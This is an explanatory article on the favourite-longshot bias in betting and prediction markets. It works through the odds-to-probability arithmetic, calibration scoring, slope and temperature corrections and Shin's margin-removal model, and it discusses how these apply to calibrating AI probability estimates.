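# The favourite-longshot bias and one-parameter correction of AI probability estimates

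## Odds, probabilities and calibration

The favourite-longshot bias is a regular error in betting prices, which imply too high a chance for longshots (outcomes the market rates as unlikely) and too low a chance for favourites (outcomes it rates as likely). People who back longshots therefore lose more per unit staked than people who back favourites. In *Calculating the Bookmaker's Margin*, Hegarty and Whelan (2023) sorted the bets on 84,230 European soccer matches by their estimated chance of winning. Bets in the lowest tenth lost 17% on average, while those in the highest tenth lost only 2%.

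A formula with one adjustable parameter can describe most of this error, and bettors and statisticians use such formulas to turn prices into better probabilities. The probabilities that AI systems produce are often systematically wrong too, so a one-parameter formula might also correct them.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can provide probabilities in several ways. It can forecast an event, for example by giving a 30% chance to a cut in interest rates before March, or it can answer a question and state its confidence in the answer. A researcher can also compute the probability that the model assigned to the answer's tokens, the pieces of text from which it builds its output. Stated confidence and token probability are not interchangeable. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) changed only the text before each answer, and the average token probability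 of the same answers rose from 0.15 to 0.73.

AI forecasts of events have recently become good enough to be worth correcting. In a summer 2026 contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that this gap was far from statistically significant. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its own benchmark.

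### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds are the amount a bookmaker pays back, stake included, for each unit on a winning bet. In a tennis match with the favourite at 1.25 and the longshot at 4.00, a one-unit bet on the longshot returns either 4 units or nothing. If the longshot wins a fraction f of such matches, the average return is 4f, so the bettor breaks even when f is one quarter. The break-even win rate is therefore one divided by the decimal odds, and these inverse odds are 0.80 for the favourite and 0.25 for the longshot. *Basics of Betting Markets* (Whelan, 2026) uses this relationship as the starting point for the economics of betting.

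The inverse odds, 0.80 and 0.25, add up to 1.05. One of the two players has to win, so real probabilities would add up to 1, and the extra 0.05 is the overround. (Some writers, including Whelan, call the whole sum the overround.) If a bettor stakes 0.80 on the favourite and 0.25 on the longshot, the bookmaker pays back 1 whoever wins and keeps 0.05, which is 4.8% of the 1.05 staked.

The simplest way to remove the margin is to divide each implied probability by their sum, which gives 76.2% for the favourite and 23.8% for the longshot. This is correct if bets on either player lose at the same average rate, but under a favourite-longshot bias, bets on the longshot lose more. Suppose the longshot wins 21% of the time. At odds of 4.00, a bet on it returns an average of 0.84 per unit staked, a loss of 16%. The favourite wins the other 79% of the time, so a bet on it at 1.25 returns 0.9875, a loss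 of a little over 1%. In this case, dividing by the sum makes the longshot's probability nearly three percentage points too high and the favourite's too low by the same amount.

### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated when they agree with observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated model gives 70% to each of 100 events, about 70 of them should happen (*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, 2026). Calibration can't be judged from a single forecast, so an analyst has to collect many, group those with similar probabilities into bins, and count how often the events in each bin happened. The reliability table below shows the results for two invented forecasters, one bold and one timid, who have each used five probabilities a thousand times.

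| Stated probability | Events that happened, per 1,000: bold forecaster | Events that happened, per 1,000: timid forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 146 | 12 |
| 20% | 303 | 111 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 80% | 697 | 889 |
| 95% | 854 | 988 |

A calibrated forecaster would have 50 in the top row, 200 in the next and so on. The bold forecaster said 5% a thousand times, and 146 of those events happened. Of the events given 95%, about 85% happened. Probabilities that are too close to 0 and 1, like these, are overconfident. The timid forecaster was underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50%, so events given 5% almost never happened and events given 95% almost always did.

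A reliability diagram plots the table with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points fall on the diagonal. The timid forecaster's points lie below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right. Whelan (2026), in *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, found the same pattern in 453,765 soccer bets and 262,638 tennis bets, where longshots won less often than their prices implied and favourites won more often.

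Calibration tables made from real data are less tidy than invented ones, and Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, warn that they can change with the analyst's choice of bins. They propose a method that picks the bins automatically. A table for one kind of event also does not necessarily apply to another. On Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, estimated that a price of 75 cents corresponded to a frequency of 88.6% in politics and 69.1% in weather.

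### Brier score and log loss

Calibration alone is a weak standard. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated but gives no indication of which days will be rainy. Analysts therefore grade forecasts with penalties that also depend on how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that do not.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all forecasts. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as the score of an unskilled predictor. Always answering with the overall frequency of events is a harder baseline to beat. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026)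 reports that this baseline scored 0.216 on questions from the exchange Polymarket, while four versions of Claude given only the question scored 0.183 to 0.192.

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An 80% forecast gives a log loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it does not, while a 50% forecast always gives 0.69. Log loss and the Brier penalty diverge for confident errors. If an event forecast at 99% does not happen, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, while the log loss rises to 6.9, and at 100% the log loss is infinite.

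Both penalties are strictly proper scoring rules, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define as penalties whose expected value is lowest when forecasters report exactly what they believe. If an event has true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

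### Log-odds, slope and intercept

A correction needs a scale on which errors like those of the bold and timid forecasters have a simple shape. Log-odds provide it. The odds of an event in this sense are p/(1 − p), so that 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% sits at 0. The scale is symmetrical around that point, with 80% at 1.39 and 20% at −1.39, 95% at 2.94 and 5% at −2.94, and it has no ends, since 0% and 100% lie infinitely far away. The correction is then a straight line:

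log-odds(corrected) = a + b × log-odds(stated)

Here b is the slope and a is the intercept. Setting a = 0 leaves only the slope, which gives the one-parameter correction of the title. A stated probability of 5% has log-odds of −2.94. With b = 1.5, these become −4.42, a probability of about 1.2%. With b = 0.6, they become −1.77, or about 14.6%. Both figures are in the top row of the table above. A slope of 0.6 corrects each of the bold forecaster's stated probabilities to the observed frequency, and a slope of 1.5 does the same for the timid forecaster.

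Multiplying log-odds by b is the same as raising the odds to the power b, which is easy to do by hand without logarithms. Odds of 1 to 4 raised to the power 1.5 are 1 to 8, which turns 20% into 11.1%. A probability of 50% doesn't change, since odds of 1 to 1 remain 1 to 1 at any power. As long as b is positive, the correction also keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can repair calibration but cannot improve how well the model ranks events by likelihood.

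The intercept, a, moves every probability in the same direction. With b = 1 and a = −0.5, a stated 5% becomes 3.1%, 50% becomes 37.8% and 95% becomes 92.0%. A negative intercept therefore corrects overestimation, where stated probabilities are too high across the whole range.

Other fields use the same line under other names. Machine-learning researchers call the slope correction temperature scaling and report the temperature T = 1/b. Medical statisticians use the slope and intercept to measure how far predicted risks differ from actual ones, and *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) describes a slope above 1 as under-confident and one below 1 as over-confident. Psychologists use the terms over-extremity and under-extremity. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells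 showed cancerous cells, and their average slope at the start was about 0.28. At that slope, ignoring a small intercept, a novice's estimate of 5% corresponded to an actual probability of roughly 30%.

### Opposite errors

The favourite-longshot bias is a form of underconfidence. Prices are too high for longshots and too low for favourites, so they are too close to 50%, and a slope above 1 corrects them. In the tennis match, a slope of about 1.14 moves the longshot from 23.8% to its true 21%. The bias can be much stronger, as in political contracts traded between two days and a month before they closed, for which Le fitted a slope of 1.83. That slope turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 83%.

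Much of the evidence on language models points the other way, toward overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to 11 models, which reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. This gap is a difference between averages rather than a fitted slope, and it reversed on easy tests, where the models were underconfident. *Safety-Flag* (2026) examined language models used as content moderators and found that the temperatures that best calibrated the general-purpose ones ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. These correspond to slopes between 0.37 and 0.11, which would correct a reported 99% to between 85% and 62%.

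The same formula can correct both errors, but the slope must be on the correct side of 1. A slope borrowed from betting would move an overconfident model's probabilities further from 50% when they should move closer to it. The table shows how this harms the bold forecaster's scores. It gives the average penalties over all five thousand forecasts, first as stated and then after corrections with different slopes.

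| Probabilities used | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.192 | 0.588 |
| Corrected with b = 0.6 | 0.184 | 0.550 |
| Corrected with b = 1.14 | 0.196 | 0.615 |
| Corrected with b = 1.5 | 0.206 | 0.701 |
| 50% for every event | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Even the mild slope from the tennis match makes the forecasts somewhat worse. With b = 1.5, the forecaster's log loss is worse than that of someone who answers 50% to every question, although the forecaster clearly knows a lot about which events will happen.

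AI systems do not always need a slope below 1. The image classifier shown to novices in the blood-cell experiment was right 94% of the time but gave cautious probabilities, because its developers had trained it on human judgements and it had picked up a human level of certainty. Some researchers think that language models hedge towards 50% when they forecast events, which would call for a slope above 1. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried this with a fixed slope of √3, about 1.73, taken from earlier work. (The paper calls the method Platt scaling, although that name more often refers to a version that also has an intercept.) The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, so the slope was too large for those forecasts, even though it came from work on language models. This does not prove that the forecasts were overconfident, since √3 would also have been too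 large if the best slope were only slightly above 1.

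## What betting records show about favourites and longshots

The longest record of the favourite-longshot bias comes from horse racing. Griffith (1949) described it in *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*, and later researchers found it at racetracks around the world. In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) measured it using all 6.4 million horse starts in American races from 1992 to 2001, about ten times as much data as anyone before them had used.

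At American racetracks, bettors' stakes go into a pool, the track keeps roughly 15% to 22%, and the winning bettors divide the rest, so the odds depend on how bettors spread their money. Betting on horses at random lost 23% of the money staked, while betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%. Bets at odds between 4/1 and 9/1 lost about 18%, and bets at 100/1 or longer lost about 61%.

Odds of 100/1 pay a profit of 100 units per unit staked, or 101 in decimal odds. A bettor at those odds breaks even if the horse wins one race in 101. A loss of 61% means the horse wins only about one race in 259. The track's share explains a small part of the difference. If the track keeps 18% and there is no bias, a horse at 100/1 would win one race in 123. Even after allowing for the track's share, then, the odds imply about twice the horse's actual chance of winning.

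Snowberg and Wolfers found similar curves in 2.7 million starts in Australia and 380,000 in Great Britain. This is good evidence that the bias is not limited to one way of setting odds, because British odds come from bookmakers and Australian bookmakers compete with a state-run pool. Curves from five earlier studies, starting with Griffith's, also resemble the modern one. The known exceptions were in Asia, where other researchers found no bias in about 5,300 races in Hong Kong and 1,700 in Japan.

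In the larger American sample, the last race of the day did not differ significantly from the others, although earlier researchers had reported that bettors turn to longshots even more in that race, when most of them are losing and want to win their money back. Bets on very strong favourites did not make a profit either, although an earlier review had suggested that they did. A bettor who knows about the bias can lose less by avoiding longshots but can't make a profit from that knowledge alone.

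### Misjudged chances or a taste for risk

The bias in racing has two main explanations. Bettors may overestimate small chances, or they may judge the chances correctly and accept a worse average return because they enjoy the possibility of a large win. If they misjudge the chances, the price reflects a mistaken probability that a formula can correct. But if they have a taste for risk, the price also includes what they pay for excitement, and a forecaster who collects no winnings would have no reason to show the same bias.

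Returns on win bets cannot show which explanation is right, because either one can fit any curve of returns. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore studied the exacta, a bet on which horse will finish first and which second. Suppose bettors treat an exacta as two bets in a row, and the two horses are at 4/1 and 9/1, with inverse odds of 0.20 and 0.10. If the 4/1 horse wins, the other horses' inverse odds total 0.80, and the 9/1 horse's share of that is 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. The exacta's price is then 0.20 × 0.125 = 0.025, or odds of 39/1. For the reverse order, the price is 0.10 × 0.20/0.90 = 0.022, or 44/1. The actual average odds on such exactas were also 39/1 and 44/1.

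Bettors with a taste for risk would see the exacta as one gamble with a small chance of a large payout. They would accept a poor return on it, as they do on a single horse at long odds, so the odds would be shorter than 39/1. Across 197,551 exactas, predictions based on misjudged chances were closer to the actual odds than predictions based on a taste for risk 58% of the time. For trifectas, which require the first three horses in order, the figure was 71%.

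Predictions based on misjudged chances were clearly more accurate, but they still missed the price of an exacta by 28% on average, compared with 34% for predictions based on risk-taking. Neither explanation worked well at long odds, and Snowberg and Wolfers warn that each covers several theories. Still, a curve with one parameter closely fits the misjudgement that the win bets imply. On that curve, bettors treat a true chance of 1% as about 1.6%.

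### Football and the reversed bias

Football bookmakers usually offer fixed odds, which means they pay winning bets at the odds agreed when the bet was placed. Cain, Law and Peel reported in 2000 that fixed-odds betting on British football showed the same bias as betting on racing. Hegarty and Whelan also found this bias in the much larger football samples described earlier.

The evidence from American team sports is less consistent. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) notes that earlier researchers found a reversed bias in bets on the winners of major-league baseball and ice hockey games. They also found it in some point-spread markets, where a bet on the favourite pays only if the team wins by more than a stated margin. When the bias is reversed, prices overstate the chances of favourites and understate those of longshots. Such prices are overconfident, so the slope that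 corrects them is below 1.

### Kalshi and Polymarket

A contract on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket pays a dollar if its outcome occurs, so its price in cents can be read as a percentage probability. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 313,972 prices of Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, all from the last ten days before the market closed. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Ignoring fees, a 60% loss on 5-cent contracts means they pay out 2% of the time instead of 5%. Contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit.

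The average return on all the contracts was about −20%. A third of the prices were 10 cents or less, and a 60% loss on that third is enough to produce the whole average, so the figure does not show that a typical contract was badly priced. The bias affected both traders who posted offers and traders who accepted them, but it was stronger among those who accepted. Bürgi and colleagues also found some signs that it was shrinking over time.

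Older exchanges had shown less of the favourite-longshot bias. According to their review, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange, did not have it. On InTrade, another exchange, it appeared only in contracts with well over ten days left to run. One explanation is that traders will not pay 95 cents today for a contract that will probably pay a dollar many months later, which keeps the prices of favourites too low.

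The results from Polymarket depend on the averaging method. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They counted purchases below 10 cents as longshots and purchases at 90 cents or more as favourites. For each purchase, they calculated what the buyer would have gained or lost by holding the contract until the outcome was known. The table gives the average returns, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

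| Method of averaging | Longshots | Favourites |
|---|---|---|
| By money staked | −19.3% (−47.0 to +8.3) | +0.83% (+0.60 to +1.07) |
| Each contract counts equally | −6.3% (−8.4 to −4.2) | +0.28% (+0.24 to +0.31) |
| Each event counts equally | +4.1% (+1.3 to +6.9) | +0.39% (+0.35 to +0.44) |

An event here is a heading under which Polymarket lists related contracts. The heading for the winner of the 2024 presidential election, for example, contained a separate contract for each candidate. The average return by contract and the average by event can have opposite signs if returns are lower in events with many contracts. Suppose longshot buyers gain 20% in an event with one contract and lose 10% on each of the nine contracts in another. They lose 7% on average over the ten contracts but gain 5% on average over the two events.

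Polymarket showed a similar pattern. Events with 26 or more contracts made up less than 1% of all events but 15% of the contracts with longshot purchases, and those purchases lost an average of 34% per contract. Weighting every event equally removed most of these large events' influence and raised the overall longshot return by 10.3 percentage points, which accounts for nearly all of the reversal.

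The gain by event also depends on a small group of events and on how a longshot is defined. Events with two to five contracts made up about 9% of all events, and their longshots gained 47%. Without them, the average would be slightly below zero. Four fifths of the events had only one contract, and their longshots lost 2.3%. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe extended the definition of a longshot to anything below 20 cents, the average by event became a loss of 4.9%.

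The loss of 19.3% by money staked has a wide confidence interval, from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%, so the data do not rule out a true loss of zero. Longshot buyers paid an average of 1.17 cents per contract, at which a winning contract returns about 85 times the stake, so a few heavily traded winners can change the total a great deal. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only purchases above 2 cents and below 10, the loss was 23.8%, with an interval from 12.8% to 34.7% that no longer included zero.

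Limiting the sample by closing date also left the loss by money staked in place, but it removed the loss by contract, despite that estimate's narrow interval. Among contracts scheduled to close at least 90 days before the data ended, longshots lost 24% by money staked but gained 31% when each contract counted equally. This suggests that most of the money spent on Polymarket longshots went into overpriced contracts, though the typical longshot may not have been overpriced.

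Which average to use depends on the purpose. Someone correcting the prices of every candidate in an election needs an average over contracts, while someone looking up one price per event needs an average over events. The same choice arises for any set of forecasts in which many questions concern one event.

### Large losses and small errors in probability

A large percentage loss on a longshot can come from a small error in its probability. At an average price of 1.17 cents, a loss of 19.3% means the contracts paid out about 0.94% of the time. The price was too high by less than a quarter of a percentage point, and a slope of about 1.05 would correct it.

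The largest errors on Polymarket were near the middle of the price range. When each contract is weighted equally, prices from 35 to 40 cents were about 5.9 percentage points too high, and prices from 60 to 65 cents were about 7.3 points too low. Correcting these errors would require slopes of roughly 1.5 and 1.6, respectively. A slope that suits mid-range prices can therefore be too strong for the cheapest contracts, even on the same exchange.

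This pattern also complicates the explanation that did best in racing, which is that bettors misjudge probabilities. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe point out that such theories predict the largest errors for very unlikely and very likely outcomes, where Polymarket's errors were smallest. Their data also do not favour explaining the pattern by a taste for risk, at least among a fixed group of gamblers. The 10% of accounts that most habitually bought longshots lost 22.0% on later longshot purchases, compared with 20.3% for other accounts.

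Returns also differed by subject. In politics and cryptocurrency, longshots lost money and favourites gained, both by contract and by money staked. In sports, longshots gained 2.4% per contract and favourites lost 0.23%. Only the favourites' interval excludes zero, and a reversed bias would produce a loss on favourites. Weather longshots lost 25% per contract but gained 25% by money staked, so it is hard to tell from returns alone which way weather prices err.

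### Slopes by subject and time

Slopes make the subjects easier to compare because they describe errors across the price range, not only at its ends. Le fitted a slope and an intercept to Kalshi prices between 5 and 95 cents, separately for six subjects and nine lengths of time before the contract closed. The table shows the slopes for six of those periods. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50 cents.

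| Subject | Under 1 hour | 3–6 hours | 24–48 hours | 2–7 days | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
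| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices were underconfident in every period shown. Sports prices were close to calibrated in the last week before the contract closed but underconfident earlier, most of all when more than a month remained. Weather prices were overconfident in the last two days and underconfident before that.

A political price of 70 cents implies odds of 2.33 to 1. The slope of 1.83 raises those odds to about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of about 83%, so a trader who took the price at face value would underestimate the probability by about 13 percentage points.

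This calculation leaves out the intercept. Political intercepts averaged almost zero, but individual ones were typically about 0.2 above or below it. An intercept of 0.2 would raise the corrected probability to about 85%, and one of −0.2 would lower it to about 79%. The slope accounts for most of the correction in this case, but an accurate figure requires the intercept too.

Le also checked the results without assuming a straight line in log-odds, using isotonic regression, which estimates the frequency of events at each price and requires only that it never fall as the price rises. At a price of 75 cents, this gave the frequencies quoted earlier, 88.6% in politics and 69.1% in weather. The other subjects were much closer to the price, with 77.6% in sports, 77.2% in finance, 74.6% in cryptocurrency and 73.8% in entertainment. With no intercept, the figures for politics and weather correspond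 to slopes of about 1.87 and 0.73. Both are close to slopes in the table, so the contrast between the two subjects does not depend on the straight-line assumption.

The exact values in the table are less reliable. Le's sample contains tens of millions of trades, but thousands of them may concern the same election or game, and these all succeed or fail together. After allowing for this, Le estimated that about half the variation among the slopes was noise. A statistical model that accounted for the noise brought the subjects' slopes closer together. The slopes for politics were still clearly above the average for all subjects, while those for weather and entertainment remained below it.

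Slopes also varied widely within politics. They ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration's actions, depending on the time remaining. One to three hours before closing, a period the table leaves out, the overall slope for politics was 0.93. Le attributes this figure to the mix of contracts traded in those hours and does not think political prices in general became overconfident.

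In political markets on Kalshi, large trades took place at prices further from the right value than small trades did. Trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. This is the opposite of what one might expect if people who stake more know more and push prices towards the right value. The difference on Polymarket was smaller and could have been due to chance.

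Le also compared Kalshi's slopes with Polymarket's over the seven periods for which Polymarket's timestamps were accurate enough. The average slope for politics was 1.61 on Kalshi and 1.45 on Polymarket, so political prices were underconfident on both. The agreement was weaker within individual periods. For political contracts with more than a month to run, the slope was 1.73 on Kalshi and only 1.08 on Polymarket. Applying that Kalshi slope to a Polymarket price of 70 cents would give a probability of 81%, while Polymarket's own slope gives about 71%.

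### The last hours before an outcome

More detailed studies of weather and sports suggest that prices can err in opposite directions just before an outcome. Qiu and Qiu (2026) examined contracts on the highest temperature of the day in ten cities in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*. Each event usually had between 7 and 11 contracts for different temperature ranges. Six hours before the usual daily peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents paid out about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Longshots were overpriced mainly 30 to 48 hours before the peak, and by less than one percentage point.

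If an 85-cent contract pays out 75% of the time, the slope that corrects it is about 0.63, close to Le's slopes for weather in the final hours. The same slope would raise the estimate for a 5-cent contract to 13%. Qiu and Qiu found that longshots at that stage were only slightly underpriced, so a slope chosen for the favourites would raise the longshots' probabilities far too much.

They also fitted a more flexible curve to prices from December to May and applied it to prices from July. It did not significantly improve the Brier score or the log loss, partly because few contracts were in the range where the prices were most wrong, so correcting a real error there made little difference to the average score. The July test included only 310 events, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

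Sports prices erred the other way. Moshrefi analysed 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games from March to May 2026. Prices were close to calibrated between four hours and 30 minutes before the end of a game. In the last ten minutes they were strongly underconfident, with fitted slopes of 1.62 for basketball, 2.05 for baseball and 4.56 for ice hockey. Le's slope of 1.10 for the last hour of sports contracts averages over these final minutes and the earlier part of the hour, when prices were closer to calibrated.

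Those slopes come from fits that also included an intercept. When Moshrefi fitted the slope correction alone to the same trades, the values were only 1.27 to 1.31. With a gap that large, probably neither curve has the right shape. In the last ten minutes of hockey games, contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never paid out, while most of those above 50 cents did. Payout frequency therefore rose with price more like a step than like the gentle curve that a slope correction produces. The slopes are also less certain than they would be with 23 million independent trades, because all the trades on one team in one game share a single outcome.

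Moshrefi found another kind of error in parlays, which combine bets on several games and pay only if all of them win. The sample included only parlays whose individual bets came from the well-calibrated middle period. Parlays priced at 30 cents won about 24% of the time, and those at 40 cents about 30%. Moshrefi examined prices up to 60 cents and found them too high across the whole range. A slope correction cannot remove this overestimation because the correction leaves a price of 50 cents unchanged.

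No single slope can fit all these prices. A slope of 1.83 converts a price of 75 cents to a probability of 88%, which is right for Kalshi's political contracts but 19 percentage points too high for its weather contracts. A compromise slope of 1.2 gives 79%, which is about ten points too low for politics and ten too high for weather. The right slope also depends on the time left before a contract closes, so one slope per subject would not be enough. For sports contracts priced at 75 cents, Le's slopes give 76% a few days before closing and 87% more than a month before.

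## One-parameter corrections and how their parameter is found

Dividing the inverse odds by their sum removes the bookmaker's margin but leaves the favourite-longshot bias in place. Other methods reduce the bias as they remove the margin, and the best known have one free parameter each. The size of the margin determines the parameter's value, so it can be calculated without any match results. A language model's probabilities contain no margin, so for AI forecasts the value must come from another source, and that source matters as much as the formula.

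### Four ways to remove the margin

In the formulas below, r is the inverse odds of an outcome, B is the sum of the inverse odds of all outcomes, and p is the corrected probability. The inverse odds in the earlier tennis match were 0.80 and 0.25, so B is 1.05.

Proportional normalisation is the division by the sum:

p = r / B

It has no free parameter.

The power method raises every inverse odds to the same exponent k:

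p = r^k, with k chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1

Inverse odds are below 1, so an exponent above 1 shrinks them all, and the smallest ones fall by the largest proportion. The total falls as k rises, so only one value of k brings it to 1. In the tennis match, the total is 1.050 at k = 1, 1.024 at k = 1.05 and 1.000 at k = 1.10, which gives probabilities of 78.2% and 21.8%.

The odds-ratio method uses odds in the statistical sense, p/(1 − p), and divides them all by the same number c:

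p/(1 − p) = (1/c) × r/(1 − r), with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1

The inverse odds of 0.80 and 0.25 correspond to statistical odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 3. Two probabilities add up to 1 when their odds multiply to 1, so c is the square root of 4 × 1/3, or 1.155. Dividing both odds by c gives probabilities of 77.6% and 22.4%. The method treats the margin as plain overestimation and subtracts 0.144 from the log-odds of both outcomes, which is an intercept correction with the slope left at 1.

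Shin's method has a more complicated formula:

p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z) r²/B) − z] / [2(1 − z)], with z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1

In the tennis match, z is 0.051 and the probabilities are 77.5% and 22.5%. When there are only two outcomes, subtracting half the overround (here 0.025) from each inverse odds is a shortcut to the same answer, according to the documentation for *implied*, an R package for converting odds.

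The last column of the table shows the slope that would turn the proportional probabilities into those of each method.

| Method | Parameter | Favourite | Longshot | Equivalent slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | none | 76.2% | 23.8% | 1.00 |
| Shin | z = 0.051 | 77.5% | 22.5% | 1.06 |
| Odds-ratio | c = 1.155 | 77.6% | 22.4% | 1.07 |
| Power | k = 1.10 | 78.2% | 21.8% | 1.10 |

All three corrections are in the right direction but smaller than the slope of 1.14 that fits a longshot with a true chance of 21%.

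The methods differ less when a contest is close. In one of the package's examples, a football match has odds of 2.05 for a home win, 3.20 for a draw and 3.80 for an away win. Proportional normalisation gives 45.9%, 29.4% and 24.7%, and the power method gives 46.7%, 29.1% and 24.2%. Shin's probabilities lie between the two.

### Insiders and the meaning of z

The economist Hyun Song Shin derived his formula in the early 1990s from a model of a bookmaker whose customers include insiders. *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (Whelan, 2024) describes the model as one in which a fraction z of the money comes from people who already know the winner. Each of the other bettors is certain that one competitor will win, and the share who back each competitor equals its true probability. The bookmaker knows these probabilities but can't tell which customers are insiders.

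When a competitor with probability p of winning does win, the bookmaker pays all the insiders, who placed a fraction z of the bets, and the ordinary bettors who backed that competitor, whose bets make up a fraction (1 − z)p. The competitor wins with probability p, so the expected payout per unit of odds offered is zp + (1 − z)p². A bookmaker who maximises profit, with a cap on the sum of the inverse odds, sets each competitor's inverse odds in proportion to the square root of that expression.

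With no insiders, the square root is simply p, and the odds have no bias. With z = 0.05, it is 0.805 for an outcome with a true probability of 80%, which is almost no distortion, but 0.024 for one with a true probability of 1%, more than twice the true probability. The bookmaker shortens the odds on longshots because paying insiders who back a winning longshot is expensive.

The formula for recovering probabilities also assumes that the bookmaker makes no profit on average. Under that assumption, (1 − z)p² + zp = r²/B for every outcome. With two outcomes, subtracting one equation from the other eliminates z and gives the shortcut p₁ − p₂ = r₁ − r₂. The difference between 0.80 and 0.25 is 0.55, so the two probabilities, which must add up to 1, are 0.775 and 0.225.

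Researchers have used z to estimate how much of the money in a betting market comes from insiders. Whelan argues that z does not measure this, because the assumption that bookmakers make no profit is false. Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power, reported keeping 10.7% of the money staked with its British and Irish sportsbook in 2022 and 11.8% in 2023. Under the no-profit assumption, a bookmaker without insiders would have no overround, so the calculation counts any overround as evidence of insiders. For a contest between two equal players, z equals the overround, so a 5% overround produces an estimate that insiders placed 5% of the money, even if there are no insiders.

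In a more realistic model, bettors disagree about the probabilities and bet only when the odds look good to them. The bookmaker still sets odds with a favourite-longshot bias, and those odds still produce a positive z when there are no insiders.

Whelan then calculated z for the football matches in Hegarty and Whelan's sample and for about 58,000 professional tennis matches. Its correlation with the overround was 0.99 in football and 0.97 in tennis. In the English Premier League, the average overround was 4.8% and the average z was 2.4%, while in Scotland's fourth tier they were 9.3% and 4.7%. Inside information might be easier to get in obscure leagues, but bookmakers also have less competition there and spread their research costs over fewer bets.

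The returns are harder to reconcile with insider betting. The average loss across all the football bets was 7.8%. If 3.5% of bettors (the average z in that sample) had known the winner in advance, the average loss would have been only 1.4%, far less than bookmakers' accounts imply.

Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026) raise a different objection to Shin's model in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*. They reason that smaller margins should mean fewer insiders and therefore less accurate odds, but found no significant relationship between margins and accuracy. This is weaker evidence against the model, because Shin assumes that the bookmaker knows the true probabilities regardless of the number of insiders.

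Whelan criticises the interpretation of z, but the formula can still produce good probabilities. It lowers the probabilities of longshots by a larger proportion than those of favourites, and the strength of this correction depends on the margin.

### The power method and temperature scaling

The power method is the same correction as temperature scaling, applied to the proportional probabilities. Let q = r/B be the proportional probability of an outcome. Raising every q to the power k and dividing by the new total gives

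q^k / Σ q^k = r^k / Σ r^k = r^k

The first step works because B^k cancels from the numerator and denominator. The second works because the power method chooses k so that the r^k add up to 1.

A machine-learning classifier gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Temperature scaling divides every score by T before this step. If the score is ln q, its exponential after the division is q^(1/T), which is the expression above with k = 1/T. The tennis match's exponent of 1.10 therefore corresponds to a temperature of 0.91. The *implied* package reports 1/k as its exponent, so the 0.942 it gives for the football match is already a temperature.

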